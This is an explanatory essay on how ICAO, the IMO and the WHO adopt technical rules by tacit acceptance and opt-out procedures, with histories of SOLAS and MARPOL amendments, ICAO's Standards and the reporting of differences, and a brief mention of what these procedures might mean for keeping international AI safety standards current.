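# Opt-out and tacit-acceptance rulemaking at ICAO, the IMO and the WHO, and whether it could keep AI safety standards current

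## What is opt-out rulemaking, and what problem does it solve?

Under opt-out rulemaking, a rule adopted by a majority of states binds every member state except those that refuse it in the permitted way and by the deadline. Three specialised agencies of the United Nations make at least some of their rules like this: the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets technical rules for international flight; the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which does the same for shipping; and the World Health Organization (WHO), whose health regulations govern how states report and respond to outbreaks that may cross borders. Most international law instead binds only the states that actively accept it, which creates the difficulty that opt-out rulemaking addresses.

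### The consent rule and its cost

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980), a 1969 agreement on how states make, change and end treaties, sets out this rule in Article 34. Article 40 applies it to amendments, so an amendment does not bind a party that does not agree to it. The old text still governs that party's dealings with the parties that accepted the change, and two versions of one treaty can be in force at once.

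This does little harm to a border treaty, which nobody expects to revise every other year, but ship safety rules need more frequent updates. The 1960 version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) took effect on 26 May 1965. It needed only fifteen acceptances, including seven from countries with at least a million gross tons of shipping each (gross tonnage is a measure of ship size). Amending it was harder. After the IMO adopted an amendment, two thirds of all the parties had to formally accept it, including two thirds of the governments on the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee. The amendment then took effect twelve months later.

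Governments adopted amendments in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969 and 1971, and two more sets in 1973, one general and one on grain. That makes seven. According to i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1960*, an entry in a database of shipping law, none of them has ever entered into force, meaning that none became legally binding. (The IMO speaks of six, because it counts the years.)

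According to the IMO's *Conventions*, a public guide to its treaties, states adopted a completely new SOLAS convention in 1974 that included all the stalled amendments along with some minor changes. Disagreement over the content therefore does not seem to explain the delay. The new convention replaced the old one in May 1980, so the earliest amendments took about fourteen years to become binding, and did so only because states had replaced the whole treaty.

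Much of the difficulty came from the two-thirds threshold, because the number of acceptances needed grew as more states joined. With fifteen parties, an amendment needed ten acceptances. With ninety, it needed sixty, four times the number required to bring the convention into force. The rule also made no distinction between objecting and not responding, so a government with no view on grain cargoes counted against the grain amendments as much as an opponent did.

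The 1960 text already contained half of an opt-out procedure. Once two-thirds of the parties had accepted an amendment, it would have bound all of them, including those that had said nothing, except any that declared beforehand that they did not accept it. No amendment reached two-thirds, so this rule was never used. The 1974 convention made silence count as acceptance at the earlier stage too. For most of the technical annexes, an amendment now counts as accepted two years after the IMO sends it out, or after another period of at least one year chosen by the Maritime Safety Committee, unless enough parties object first. The IMO reports that amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

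The IMO is describing its own invention here, but a record of none out of seven is hard to dispute. The IMO and the WHO also kept the older rule for changes to their founding treaties, which allows a rough comparison. Going by the dates in the WHO's *Constitution*, four sets of changes to it that did take effect needed between just under four and just over eight years. The latest of these, from May 1998, took effect in September 2005, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to articles 24 and 25 of the Constitution*. The WHO's *Constitution of the World Health Organization* notes that a further change, which the Health Assembly adopted in 1965, has not yet come into force. At the IMO, changes from November 1993 took nine years, according to i-law's *Amendments to Articles 16, 17 and 19 of the IMO Convention*, and i-law's *Amendments to Articles 16, 17, 18, 19 and 81* still lists a package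 from December 2021 as not in force. The comparison with safety rules is loose, because these changes concern matters such as the size of governing bodies, and governments may feel no hurry about them. It does suggest that the delay comes from the older rule rather than from anything particular to shipping.

### The terms

*Explicit acceptance* is the older rule, under which an amendment takes effect only after a set number of states have formally accepted it. The two-thirds requirement in the 1960 convention is an example. *Tacit acceptance* is the IMO's form of opt-out rulemaking, in which an amendment counts as accepted on a set date unless enough parties object first. The 1974 convention, for example, sets a two-year period. *Opt-out rulemaking* is the wider term and covers all three agencies. In May 2022, for instance, the WHO notified states of changes to its health regulations, in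 a letter that the Government of Canada has published, and gave them until 1 December 2023 to refuse, after which a refusal would "have no effect".

A *blocking threshold* is the number or share of objecting states that stops a rule for everyone. For most of SOLAS it is more than one third of the parties, or parties that together own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. (The threshold is sometimes misdescribed. Abashidze (2025), in *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions*, writes as if an amendment failed only when all states rejected it, which would make blocking close to impossible.)

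How a state opts out of a rule on its own depends on the agency. At ICAO it files a *difference*, a notice that its own rules or practice depart from an ICAO Standard. A country might file one, for example, because it keeps its own system of runway markings. At the WHO it can send a *rejection*, a notice that it will not be bound by a regulation or an amendment, as Slovakia did with the 2022 amendments. It can also make a *reservation*, by which it accepts a rule except for a stated part. Reservations are common outside the WHO too. Hungary, for example, joined the 1960 SOLAS convention but declared that it did not consider itself committed to two provisions on admitting nuclear-powered ships to foreign ports.

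These procedures are consistent with the consent rule, because Article 40 of the Vienna Convention applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides", and the treaties behind them do provide otherwise. A state consents once, when it joins, to a procedure for making rules whose content it cannot yet know. Some governments recognised early that this could bind them to future rules. Panama signed ICAO's founding treaty in 1944 on the stated understanding that the technical annexes were "recommendations only, and not binding obligations".

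### Three agencies, three versions

The Chicago Convention of 7 December 1944 established ICAO. ICAO's members elect a Council of states every three years. The Council adopts Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs) on subjects from air traffic control to log books, and attaches them to the Convention as annexes. States are meant to follow the Standards, while the Recommended Practices are advisory.

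The IMO began in 1958 and now administers more than fifty conventions and agreements, most of them on safety at sea, pollution, and liability for damage. It has no power to enforce them, so governments do this, mainly for ships under their own flag and to a limited extent for foreign ships in their ports.

The WHO was founded in 1948. Every member state has a seat in its Health Assembly, which may adopt binding regulations on a short list of subjects. Its main regulations are the International Health Regulations, which the Assembly rewrote in 2005 after the SARS outbreak and has amended since.

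The table compares the procedures for ICAO's annexes, the technical annexes of SOLAS, and amendments to the International Health Regulations. The ICAO column follows the text of the Chicago Convention printed by the United Nations (1948).

| | ICAO | IMO (SOLAS) | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adopts the rule | The Council, a body of elected states | The Maritime Safety Committee, with all SOLAS parties entitled to take part | The Health Assembly, in which all members sit |
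| Majority | Two thirds of the Council | Two thirds of the parties present and voting | Simple majority of members present and voting; the 2024 amendments passed by consensus |
| Time to refuse | Three months or longer to disapprove; sixty days from adoption to report a difference from an amended Standard | Two years, unless the Committee sets another period of at least one year | Ten months from notification |
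| Effect of one refusal | The state may keep its own practice, and ICAO tells all other states | The amendment does not bind the objector | The amendment does not bind the state that rejects it |
| What stops the rule for all | Disapproval by a majority of member states | Objections from more than one third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of world merchant tonnage | Nothing, once the Assembly has adopted it |

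The three bodies differ most in what it takes to block an amendment (bottom row). At ICAO, opponents need a majority of all member states to object within three months, which is very hard to achieve. The IMO's threshold is much lower, and its tonnage test lets a handful of states with large fleets block an amendment that most governments want. At the WHO, states that dislike an amendment have to defeat it in the Assembly, because later rejections don't stop it from taking effect for other states.

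These opt-out procedures cover only technical rules. Two thirds of the ICAO Assembly must approve any amendment to the Chicago Convention itself, and at least two thirds of the member states must ratify it. The amendment then takes effect only for the states that have ratified it.

### Voting against, opting out and blocking

A state that dislikes a proposed rule can vote against it, refuse to be bound by it, or join other states to block it for everyone. People often confuse these options, but their legal effects are very different.

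A state that votes against a rule and loses is still bound by it unless it opts out. Most ICAO members cannot vote on annexes, because only the Council does. A state can also let a rule pass and reject it later. Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, which the World Health Assembly had adopted by consensus.

A state can opt out alone by giving notice before the deadline, but it always needs the support of other states to block a rule. At the WHO, a reservation, unlike a full rejection, may fail if a third of the other states object to it. At the IMO, an objection both exempts the state that sends it and counts towards the threshold for blocking the rule. ICAO keeps opting out and blocking separate, so a government can report a difference without trying to block the Standard, or register its disapproval and then comply if the attempt to block it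 fails.

Opt-out rulemaking makes it harder to be a *holdout*, a state that withholds consent and so blocks or weakens a common rule. Suppose a convention has 100 parties. Under the 1960 SOLAS rule, an amendment needs 67 acceptances, so 34 states can block it by not responding. Under the 1974 rule, it still takes 34 states to block an amendment, but they must openly object in writing to the IMO, because silence counts as acceptance.

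Opt-out rulemaking weakens the bargaining position of a government that really does object to a rule. If the rule needed that state's acceptance to proceed, the state could ask for something in return. Under an opt-out procedure it can only threaten to opt out, which gives it much less leverage if the other states are content to carry on without it. Some of the old leverage probably survives during drafting, because delegates have reason to soften a text that they expect important states to refuse.

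A state's opt-out is harmless to the others only if the rule still works without that state. Common runway markings are useful to the countries that share them even if one country uses its own, but a duty to report outbreaks fails when an outbreak starts in a country that has opted out. Opt-out rulemaking works very well when states are slow or indifferent. How much it helps when a state is determined to stay out depends on the rule's purpose and on whether that state's absence can make the rule fail.

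Delays like those under SOLAS also worry people who want international safety rules for artificial intelligence, because a test or threshold may be out of date long before two thirds of the world's governments have accepted its replacement. The notes to a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), point out that states have never amended the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and have instead adapted it through conferences every five years. The draft treaty sets a three-year interval for AI because the field changes quickly, and the notes add that the interval may need to be shorter still. A review of treaty proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), describes a plan by Trager and others for an International AI Organisation that would develop standards and monitor compliance. Such a body would need a way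 to revise its standards, and aviation and shipping are obvious places to look for one. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) draws on how states already govern other fields together and proposes a system for AI safety centred on the United Nations.

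## How does an aviation standard bind a state that never voted for it?

The state agreed to the procedure when it joined, and five articles of the Chicago Convention set out how that procedure works.

### From the treaty to the annex

Under Article 37, each state undertakes to help secure "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in regulations and procedures wherever uniformity would improve air navigation. The article also instructs ICAO to adopt Standards and Recommended Practices, and amend them when necessary, on subjects including the rules of the air, airports, pilot licences, airworthiness and accident investigation. The list ends with a catch-all for other matters of safety, regularity and efficiency. ICAO has used the catch-all to write annexes on aircraft noise and security, which the 1944 list does not mention.

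Under Article 54(l), the Council adopts the Standards and, "for convenience", designates them as annexes to the Convention. Those two words are usually read to mean that an annex is not part of the treaty itself, so the Council can amend it without states' ratification.

Article 90 requires a two-thirds vote of the Council to adopt a Standard, then gives member states at least three months to block it by majority.

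Article 38 lets an individual state depart from a Standard. A state that finds it impracticable to comply, or that "deems it necessary" to keep a different rule, must notify ICAO of the difference immediately. When the Council amends a Standard, a state that does not change its own rules to match has sixty days from adoption to give notice or say what it proposes to do.

The sixty-day limit runs out while an amendment could still fail, because Article 90 gives states at least three months to disapprove it. In practice, ICAO asks for differences much later. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they are due one month before the date states should start applying the amendment, usually about seven months after adoption.

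Article 12 prevents states from opting out of ICAO's rules of the air over the high seas. Each state must make sure that aircraft in its airspace, and aircraft on its own register wherever they are, obey the local rules on flight and manoeuvre. Over the high seas, where no state's own rules apply, the rules in force are those that ICAO makes under the Convention. When the Council adopted Annex 2, on the rules of the air, in 1948, it resolved that these were the rules Article 12 referred to. A country that assigns cruising heights in its own way can therefore keep doing so at home, but its airliners must follow ICAO's version over the high seas. Article 12 covers only how aircraft fly, so it does not affect a state's opt-out from other standards, such as those on which documents a plane has to carry.

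The Council comes close to legislating for the high seas. A government that dislikes a new rule of the air there cannot opt out on its own and would have to persuade a majority of all member states to disapprove the rule.

### Who can adopt a Standard and who can stop one

The ICAO Council can adopt a Standard for all 193 member states with the votes of 27 of its 40 members, or 14 percent of the membership. Until June 2026 the Council had 36 seats and needed 24 votes. To stop a Standard that the Council has adopted, 97 member states must register disapproval.

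If those 27 stand by their votes, the opponents need 97 of the remaining 166 states, or 58 percent, within a few months. ICAO reports that opponents have never managed this in more than 70 years. Stopping a Standard inside the Council is far easier, because 14 members can do it by withholding their votes. Most other Council business passes by consensus, but a Standard requires a formal vote.

The 40 Council members include the United States, China, India, Brazil and the larger European states (full list in Thome, 2026, *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council*). The other 153 states, including Russia, Pakistan, Kenya, the Netherlands and New Zealand, have no seat and therefore no vote on Standards. They have an indirect say because they help to elect the Council in the Assembly, where every member state has a vote. The Assembly filled the four new seats on 20 November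 2026. Ethiopia and Türkiye received 133 votes each, Oman 125 and Indonesia 110, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (2026). The next Council election is in 2028.

The expansion could not go through the opt-out procedure, because the Convention, not an annex, sets the size of the Council. States signed the amendment in Montréal on 6 October 2016, and it needed 128 ratifications. Ecuador supplied the last one on 12 June 2026, as ICAO announced three days later. Adding four seats took more than nine and a half years. Over the same period the Council regularly amended the annexes, and those changes usually applied about eight months after adoption.

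### How a Standard gets written

ICAO manages more than 12,000 Standards and Recommended Practices in 19 annexes. It says a proposal typically takes about two years to reach adoption, occasionally more or less depending on its nature and priority. Those two years seem to start fairly late in the process. InterPilot (2016), the magazine of the international pilots' federation IFALPA, described an informal phase before any amendment is drafted, in which an issue may take years to mature.

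An expert panel drafts the text, which then goes to the Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's main technical body. The Commission handles 17 of the 19 annexes, according to *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels*, a guide by IFATCA, the air traffic controllers' federation. The other two, on security and on the handling of passengers and cargo at borders, have their own panels. The Commission normally holds three nine-week sessions a year. The same amendment package that enlarged the Council raises the Commission's membership from 19 to 21. States nominate the commissioners and the Council appoints them, but ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission* says they act independently and don't represent any state or region.

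After a preliminary review, the Commission sends the draft to all member states and to industry for comment. It revises the text in light of the replies and sends the Council a final recommendation, which includes an impact assessment and an implementation plan, according to Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard*. For a state without a Council seat, the consultation is the best chance to change a Standard, because the text is final by the time the state can formally disapprove.

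The Council can skip the consultation when it considers a matter urgent, under a policy on Standards that it put before the Assembly in 2013 in ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*. The same policy limits each annex to one amendment per calendar year and asks for a high degree of stability so that states can keep their own regulations stable. Governments had complained about the number of amendments over the previous five years. A faster procedure would probably have made that problem worse, since each change at ICAO creates work for 193 national administrations.

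The steps after drafting follow a fixed timetable, which ICAO sets out in a chart on how to make a Standard and in its answers to common questions:

| Step | Usual timing |
|---|---|
| Council adopts the amendment | Normally in March |
| ICAO sends the text to all states | Within two weeks of adoption |
| States may register disapproval | For three months |
| Amendment becomes effective | About four months after adoption |
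| States report differences | Up to one month before the applicability date |
| States apply the amendment | Usually in November, about eight months after adoption |

ICAO distinguishes the effective date, when the chance to block the amendment ends, from the applicability date, by which states should have changed their own rules. The applicability date can be much later for changes that need new equipment or paperwork. In early 2022, the Council was due to adopt a new form of aircraft registration certificate that would apply from 26 November 2026.

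Once ICAO has published an applicability date, moving it takes another amendment, as the United States pointed out in a paper to ICAO's 41st Assembly. For example, COVID-19 delays made it difficult to meet the date for fitting some new aircraft with cockpit voice recorders that hold 25 hours of sound. To postpone that date, the Council had to take up two further amendments to Annex 6, which covers the operation of aircraft.

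A Standard thus takes around 32 months from proposal to application, and drafting and consultation take up about 24 of them. Opt-out rulemaking speeds up only the last part, which takes about eight months, compared with the 18 to 24 months that ship safety amendments generally need. A body that copied the procedure for a faster-moving technology would still need a quicker way to draft.

The final steps can also be too quick for some governments. The European Union's members need two to three months to agree on a common position before a vote, but ICAO Council members may receive the final documents only ten working days before the meeting. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Council Decision (EU) 2023/746* (2025) describes a case in which European representatives had to ask the ICAO Council's president to postpone an adoption, though it calls such requests extremely rare.

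### An example: Amendment 37

Annex 6, Part II covers aeroplane operations in general aviation, which includes private and business flying but not airline services. The Council adopted Amendment 37 to it at its session of 2 to 20 March 2020, along with amendments to fourteen other annexes or parts of annexes. ICAO then informed all member states by letter (AN 11/6.3.21-20/31) and asked them to report any differences.

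Seven EU countries had seats on the ICAO Council at the time, so the other twenty had no vote on the amendment. After the vote, all 27 could disapprove, comply or report a difference. Because EU law already covered the subject, they were to respond jointly, with the Commission proposing an answer and the EU's Council of ministers deciding on it. Each country then files with ICAO separately.

The European Commission's first answer, its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2020), dates from 9 October 2020 and covers the whole batch of amendments. For Amendment 37, it proposed differences on new definitions for flying in poor visibility, which would last only until the EU had updated its own operating rules. It meant another difference to be permanent, because it did not plan to adopt a rule requiring aircraft to carry a certified copy of a summary of certain agreements. These agreements transfer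 safety duties from the country where an aircraft is registered to the country where its operator is based. The Commission argued that the paperwork would burden operators to solve a problem unrelated to safety, and that ICAO was already building an online register of the agreements.

A closer check by the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, then found a difference that the first proposal had missed. Amendment 37 required a specific approval for electronic flight bags, the tablets or similar devices that replace a pilot's paper charts and manuals. EU law did not require non-commercial operators to get this approval for one class of flight-bag applications. On 22 February 2021 the Commission therefore proposed that member states report this difference too. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2021) contains the text for ICAO, which marks provisions 2.4.17.2.2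 and 2.4.17.2.3 "Not implemented". Both fall into category C, which ICAO uses for national rules that are less protective than the Standard or missing altogether. EASA would study whether to bring EU law into line later.

The second proposal came eleven months after the adoption. On ICAO's usual timetable, the amendment would have applied from November 2020, with differences due in October, but the filing may still have been in time. The Commission was working towards November 2021 for an amendment on aeronautical charts from the same session, so the Council may have set a later date for this one too. Both proposals came well after the sixty days in Article 38 ran out in May 2020.

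Amendment 37 is minor, so it is a fair example of ordinary practice. Most of the EU's differences came from slow lawmaking, and the EU refused outright only the rule on carrying documents. It never had to block the amendment or bargain over it. Other countries could apply the rule on flight bags from the start, while European private pilots could keep flying at home without the approval.

### How binding is a Standard?

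Lawyers disagree about whether a Standard is law in the full sense, because Article 38 lets a state depart from one by giving notice.

Those who think a Standard is binding can point to the wording of the Convention. An annex "becomes effective", and Article 90 goes on to refer to its "coming into force", which is odd language for mere advice. ICAO also defines a Standard as a specification whose uniform application is necessary for safety or regularity, and to which states "will conform". A Recommended Practice is only desirable, and states "will endeavour to conform" to it. If a state cannot comply with a Standard, notice is "compulsory", while ICAO merely urges states to report differences from a Recommended Practice. States have no duty to report differences from notes or guidance material. In 2022, after a review of recent accidents, the Council was due to turn a recommendation on ground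 proximity warning systems in small passenger aircraft into a Standard. The change would have made little sense if the two had the same force.

The case against treating Standards as binding starts from how easily a state can depart from them. A state decides for itself whether compliance is impracticable or a different rule is necessary, and neither the Council nor any other state has to approve its reasons. ICAO's definition of a Standard mentions only "impossibility of compliance", which is stricter than the treaty, but the treaty prevails. Article 38 also lets a state depart after the first deadline, even after ten years of compliance, provided that it gives notice immediately. On this view, a state's only firm duty is to tell others, and a Standard is a strong recommendation with a reporting requirement. Panama made an early version of this argument when it signed the Convention in 1944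 and stated that it regarded the annexes as recommendations.

Both sides agree that a state with a valid difference on file may follow its own practice at home, and that the rules of the air bind everyone over the high seas. They disagree about a state that departs from a Standard without filing a difference. If silence means acceptance, that state has broken both the Standard and its duty to notify, but if Standards are only recommendations, it has broken only the duty to notify.

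The European Commission leans towards the view that Standards are binding. Its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2022) describes states as having to respond to new measures before these "enter into force and become legally binding". EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)74* (2021) reproduces the Commission's more careful reasoning on the flight-bag rule, that some legal effects of a Standard could depend on whether a state notifies a difference and how it words the notice. The Commission has an interest in finding "legal effects", because EU law calls for a joint position only on acts that have them. But the EU courts also count texts that are not binding in international law if they can decisively influence EU legislation, so the Commission could act without proving that Standards are binding.

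I think the stronger view fits the text better, since a rule that takes effect unless a state objects is hard to describe as advice. In practice, however, the two views differ little. Article 38 is part of the treaty, so an unnotified departure breaches the Convention on either view, and Article 54 obliges the Council to report the breach to the other states. The harm is usually the same too, because another country's pilots or airlines relied on the Standard without being warned of the departure. The Convention provides no fine for this. The real consequences come from other governments, for example through safety blacklists or a refusal to recognise a country's certificates.

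A late notice may have few consequences, as a small case from 2024 suggests. ICAO's amendments to the annexes on charts and aeronautical information took effect on 28 November 2024. EASA's work on the matching EU rules ran late, and EU ministers agreed on the differences to report to ICAO three weeks after that date. Until then, the EU's rules departed from the new Standards without an agreed notice. The European Commission mentioned no consequences in its report and concluded that member states had filed their differences without undue delay.

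Silence is a weaker sign of consent at ICAO than the legal theory suggests. In its 2013 paper to the Assembly, the Council called states' notification of differences "far from satisfactory". Its auditors had found that most of the states that failed to notify properly had no effective process for comparing their own rules with the annexes. Many governments that appeared to accept a Standard had probably never checked whether they complied with it. Translation made checking harder, as did Standards that set a goal and left the method open.

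Even when states reported their differences, for years many of the notices reached other states too late to protect them. ICAO used to print differences in paper supplements, which appeared an average of 22 months after an amendment became applicable, and in one case 45 months after. ICAO has since moved to an electronic filing system, and Annex 15 separately requires each state to publish its significant differences in the aeronautical information handbook it issues for pilots and airlines.

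## How do maritime amendments take effect without ratification?

Maritime amendments take effect without ratification because the parties to the ship safety and pollution conventions agreed in advance to treat silence as acceptance of changes to most technical rules. Changes to the other rules still require formal acceptance, and governments have several ways to delay a change or stay out of it.

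### Article VIII of SOLAS

i-law's *2003 Amendments to the International Convention* reproduces the full text of Article VIII, the amendment clause of the 1974 convention. The IMO must circulate a proposal to all its members and all SOLAS parties at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it. For the vote, SOLAS parties outside the IMO join the Committee, and the two-thirds majority counts only if at least a third of all parties are present.

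The two-year waiting period starts when the IMO sends out the amendment, and a two-thirds vote at adoption can shorten it to as little as one year. Unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of world tonnage, object, the amendment enters into force six months after the period ends. An amendment therefore takes at least 18 months to enter into force after the IMO sends it out.

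A small change from 2026 shows the sequence. The Committee wanted stability calculations for ships that carry industrial workers to sites at sea to assume that each worker weighs 90 kilograms. LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, gives the new figure in its *IMO MSC 111 Meeting summary* (2026). The Committee approved the draft in June 2025, the IMO circulated it that autumn, and nobody commented. According to the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), the Committee adopted the change at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026, and it is due to count as accepted on 1 July 2027 and enter into force on 1 January 2028. Between May 2026 and July 2027, governments that agree with the new weight don't need to send the IMO anything.

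### What one state's objection does

A state that objects to an amendment is exempt from it until it withdraws the objection. The United Kingdom, for instance, objected in December 1993 to a set of amendments that the Committee had adopted in April 1992. The amendments entered into force for the other parties on 1 October 1994, according to i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974*.

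Ships carry certificates from their flag state (the country where they are registered), and foreign ports normally accept these as proof that a ship meets the rules. If a state objects to an amendment, the parties that accepted it no longer have to honour the objector's certificates on the matters it covers. When France joined, it made a reservation declaring this provision contrary to international law and refusing to let others invoke it against French ships.

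A government that only needs more time can instead exempt itself from an amendment before it enters into force. The exemption lasts up to a year, or longer if the Committee allowed for that at adoption, and other parties must go on accepting the government's certificates. Egypt applied the amendments of December 1992 exactly a year after everyone else, and Panama had a one-year exemption from a rule adopted in 1994.

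Unlike an ICAO member, a SOLAS party can't change its mind later, because objections count only within the acceptance period. After the one-year exemption runs out, a government that dislikes a rule it failed to oppose can either ask the Committee to amend the rule again or leave the treaty. Leaving takes a year's notice and is possible only after five years of membership. A state that joins SOLAS late also takes on all the amendments accepted up to that point.

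A government that does not object to an amendment is bound by it internationally, but shipowners usually answer to national law, which may also need changing. Britain dealt with this in 2023 through an ambulatory reference, a clause that makes a national law follow a treaty text as it changes. *MIN 704(M) Amendments to SOLAS Chapter II-1* (2023), a British government notice, describes how the clause gave legal effect to three SOLAS resolutions on ship construction. Without a device like this, the need to pass national legislation can bring back the delay that tacit acceptance removes at the IMO.

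### MARPOL's two routes

MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships, dates from 1973. Its annexes contain the technical rules on oil, chemicals, sewage, garbage and air pollution. South Africa's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986* (1986), published by acts.co.za, reproduces the treaty in a schedule, including Article 16, which governs amendments.

Amendments to the annexes usually take effect by tacit acceptance. The waiting period lasts at least ten months, and the amendment enters into force six months after that period ends, or about 16 months after adoption. The IMO expects the same interval for its Net-Zero Framework, a proposed set of rules on ships' greenhouse gas emissions, if states adopt it. For example, an amendment on identifying harmful substances in packaged form was to count as accepted on 1 September 2015 and enter into force on 1 March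 2016. No objection arrived, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendments To Annex III of the Protocol of 1978*, an entry in a treaty database.

The alternative is explicit acceptance. When the IMO's environment committee adopts an amendment to an annex, it can require formal acceptance by two thirds of the parties, who must together have at least half of world tonnage. Article 16 sets no special majority for the committee's decision to require this. The amendment then binds only the states that have accepted it. Opponents who cannot defeat a measure outright have good reason to push for explicit acceptance, because governments that do nothing then hold the measure up.

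At any time before an annex amendment enters into force, a single party can also notify the IMO that the amendment will not bind it without its express approval. This suits a government that has no problem with the content but must consult its parliament first. The notice is not worded as an objection, so it probably doesn't count towards the blocking threshold. A party can still give notice in the last six months before entry into force, when it is too late to block the amendment. MARPOL treats a party that declines an annex amendment as a non-party for that amendment only.

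### What silence cannot change

SOLAS requires explicit acceptance for changes to its articles, which include the amendment procedure, and to Chapter I of its annex. Chapter I contains the general provisions, including those on surveys, certificates and the inspection of foreign ships in port. Governments were willing to let lifeboat specifications change without their signature, but not the rules on who may board and detain a ship. A change to the articles or Chapter I must be accepted by two thirds of the parties, and it binds only those that accept it.

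Under MARPOL, new annexes and amendments to the articles or to Protocol II, which deals with arbitration, need acceptance by two thirds of the parties, together holding half of world tonnage. Article 16 also requires an amendment to an annex to relate to the substance of that annex, which makes it harder to add an unrelated subject to an existing annex.

SOLAS has no such rule about new subjects, and i-law's list of amendments includes six new chapters adopted between 1994 and 2014, all under the tacit procedure. MARPOL's rules on air pollution, by contrast, came in a new annex, Annex VI, through a 1997 protocol that states had to ratify. The IMO counts 108 parties to it. MARPOL as a whole had 162 in December 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *International Maritime Organization*, so a third of them are still outside Annex VI almost thirty years later. Explicit acceptance still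 worked here because the large registries ratified, and the 54 states outside Annex VI register less than 2 percent of the world's tonnage.

### Who can block an amendment

Blocking an amendment to MARPOL Annex VI takes objections from one third of its 108 parties, or 36. For the annexes on oil and chemicals, which bind all 162 MARPOL parties, it takes 54. Blocking a SOLAS amendment takes objections from more than a third of its roughly 168 parties, or about 57.

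Letting a third of the parties block an amendment by objecting adds less protection than it seems to. If all 108 parties to Annex VI voted on an amendment, 37 votes against would defeat it, because adoption needs 72. A group that can collect the 36 objections needed to block it afterwards would have been only one vote short of defeating it in the committee. The objection rule mainly helps governments that missed the meeting, changed their minds or abstained, since abstentions don't count in the vote.

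Tonnage does not count at the adoption stage, where China and the Marshall Islands have one vote each. The tonnage test gives the governments with the largest registries a second chance to block an amendment after losing the adoption vote. Ship Management International's *ICS publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table*, a report on figures from the International Chamber of Shipping (a shipowners' association), lists the ten largest flags by tonnage as China, Greece, Hong Kong, Japan, Singapore, the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama. Hong Kong is not a party in its own right, so its ships would presumably count with China's.

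Each country's share of world tonnage shifts as owners move ships between flags. In recent years Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together have registered roughly two fifths of the total or somewhat more, and Singapore and the Bahamas would bring that past half. These five governments could therefore block a SOLAS amendment that more than 160 others supported. Governments without large fleets would need about 57 objections to block one.

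Much of a state's tonnage can also belong to foreign owners. Abashidze points out that under the law of the sea each state sets its own conditions for registering ships. There must be a "genuine link" between ship and state, but the term has no accepted definition, and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has held that other states cannot deny a ship's nationality because the link is missing. Several of the largest flags are open registers, which accept foreign-owned ships. The Marshall Islands has fewer than 50,000 people, and its weight at the IMO comes from shipowners elsewhere who chose its flag.

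There is still a reasonable case for the tonnage test. Flag states have to apply the rules to their ships and issue the certificates, and an amendment that half of the world's fleet ignored would not achieve much. But tonnage reflects only flag states' interests. A coastal state with few ships may have the most to lose from an oil spill or an unidentified vessel, and the test gives it no extra weight for that.

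This issue is central to a current dispute over ship tracking. Under the long-range identification and tracking system, ships report their positions every six hours, and coastal states pay a fee for the reports. Angola and other states proposed making the routine reports free. Supporters argued that the fee kept developing countries and small island states from using a system that helps with search and rescue and maritime security. Liberia replied that nobody had shown the fee to be the main obstacle, and some delegations feared that too much of the cost would shift to flag states.

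The Committee approved the draft in May 2026 and is due to consider it for adoption at its next session in December. The Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Panama reserved their positions, though they can formally object only after adoption. The Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* (2026), a summary from a professional body for mariners, warned that these reservations could lead to the amendment failing the tonnage test. The four states probably register a little under half of the world's tonnage. If Singapore, which had raised concerns about the cost and technical effects, also objected, the total could reach the half needed to block the amendment.

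I think the threat of objection matters even if no state objects. Committee members know roughly how much tonnage the states with doubts hold, and they have little reason to adopt an amendment that will fail a year later.

### The four-year cycle

Tacit acceptance made amendments so easy that they became frequent. i-law's list shows SOLAS amendments entering into force on twenty dates between 2006 and 2017, with at least one every year. The Committee had agreed in 1991 to bring amendments into force only every four years, but it let the practice lapse. It reinstated the four-year cycle in May 2014, in the IMO's *Guidance on Entry into Force of Amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2014).

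Under the guidance, amendments should enter into force on 1 January 2020, 1 January 2024 and every fourth year after that. An amendment adopted less than 18 months before one of these dates has to wait for the next. Amendments adopted over two years thus arrived together on 1 January 2020, and the wait now depends heavily on when in the cycle the Committee acts:

| Adopted | Enters into force | Approximate wait |
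|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 1 January 2020 | 43 months |
| November 2016 | 1 January 2020 | 37 months |
| June 2017 | 1 January 2020 | 30 months |
| May 2018 | 1 January 2020 | 19 months |
| June 2025 (pilot transfer) | 1 January 2028 | 30 months |
| May 2026 | 1 January 2028 | 19 months |
| December 2026 (ship tracking, if adopted) | 1 January 2032 | 60 months |

The amendments in the last two rows were adopted seven months apart but take effect four years apart. An amendment that just misses the cut-off waits five and a half years, and the average wait would be three and a half years if adoptions were spread evenly over the cycle. The IMO's estimate of 18 to 24 months, which either predates the cycle's return or ignores it, now fits only amendments adopted late in a cycle or outside it.

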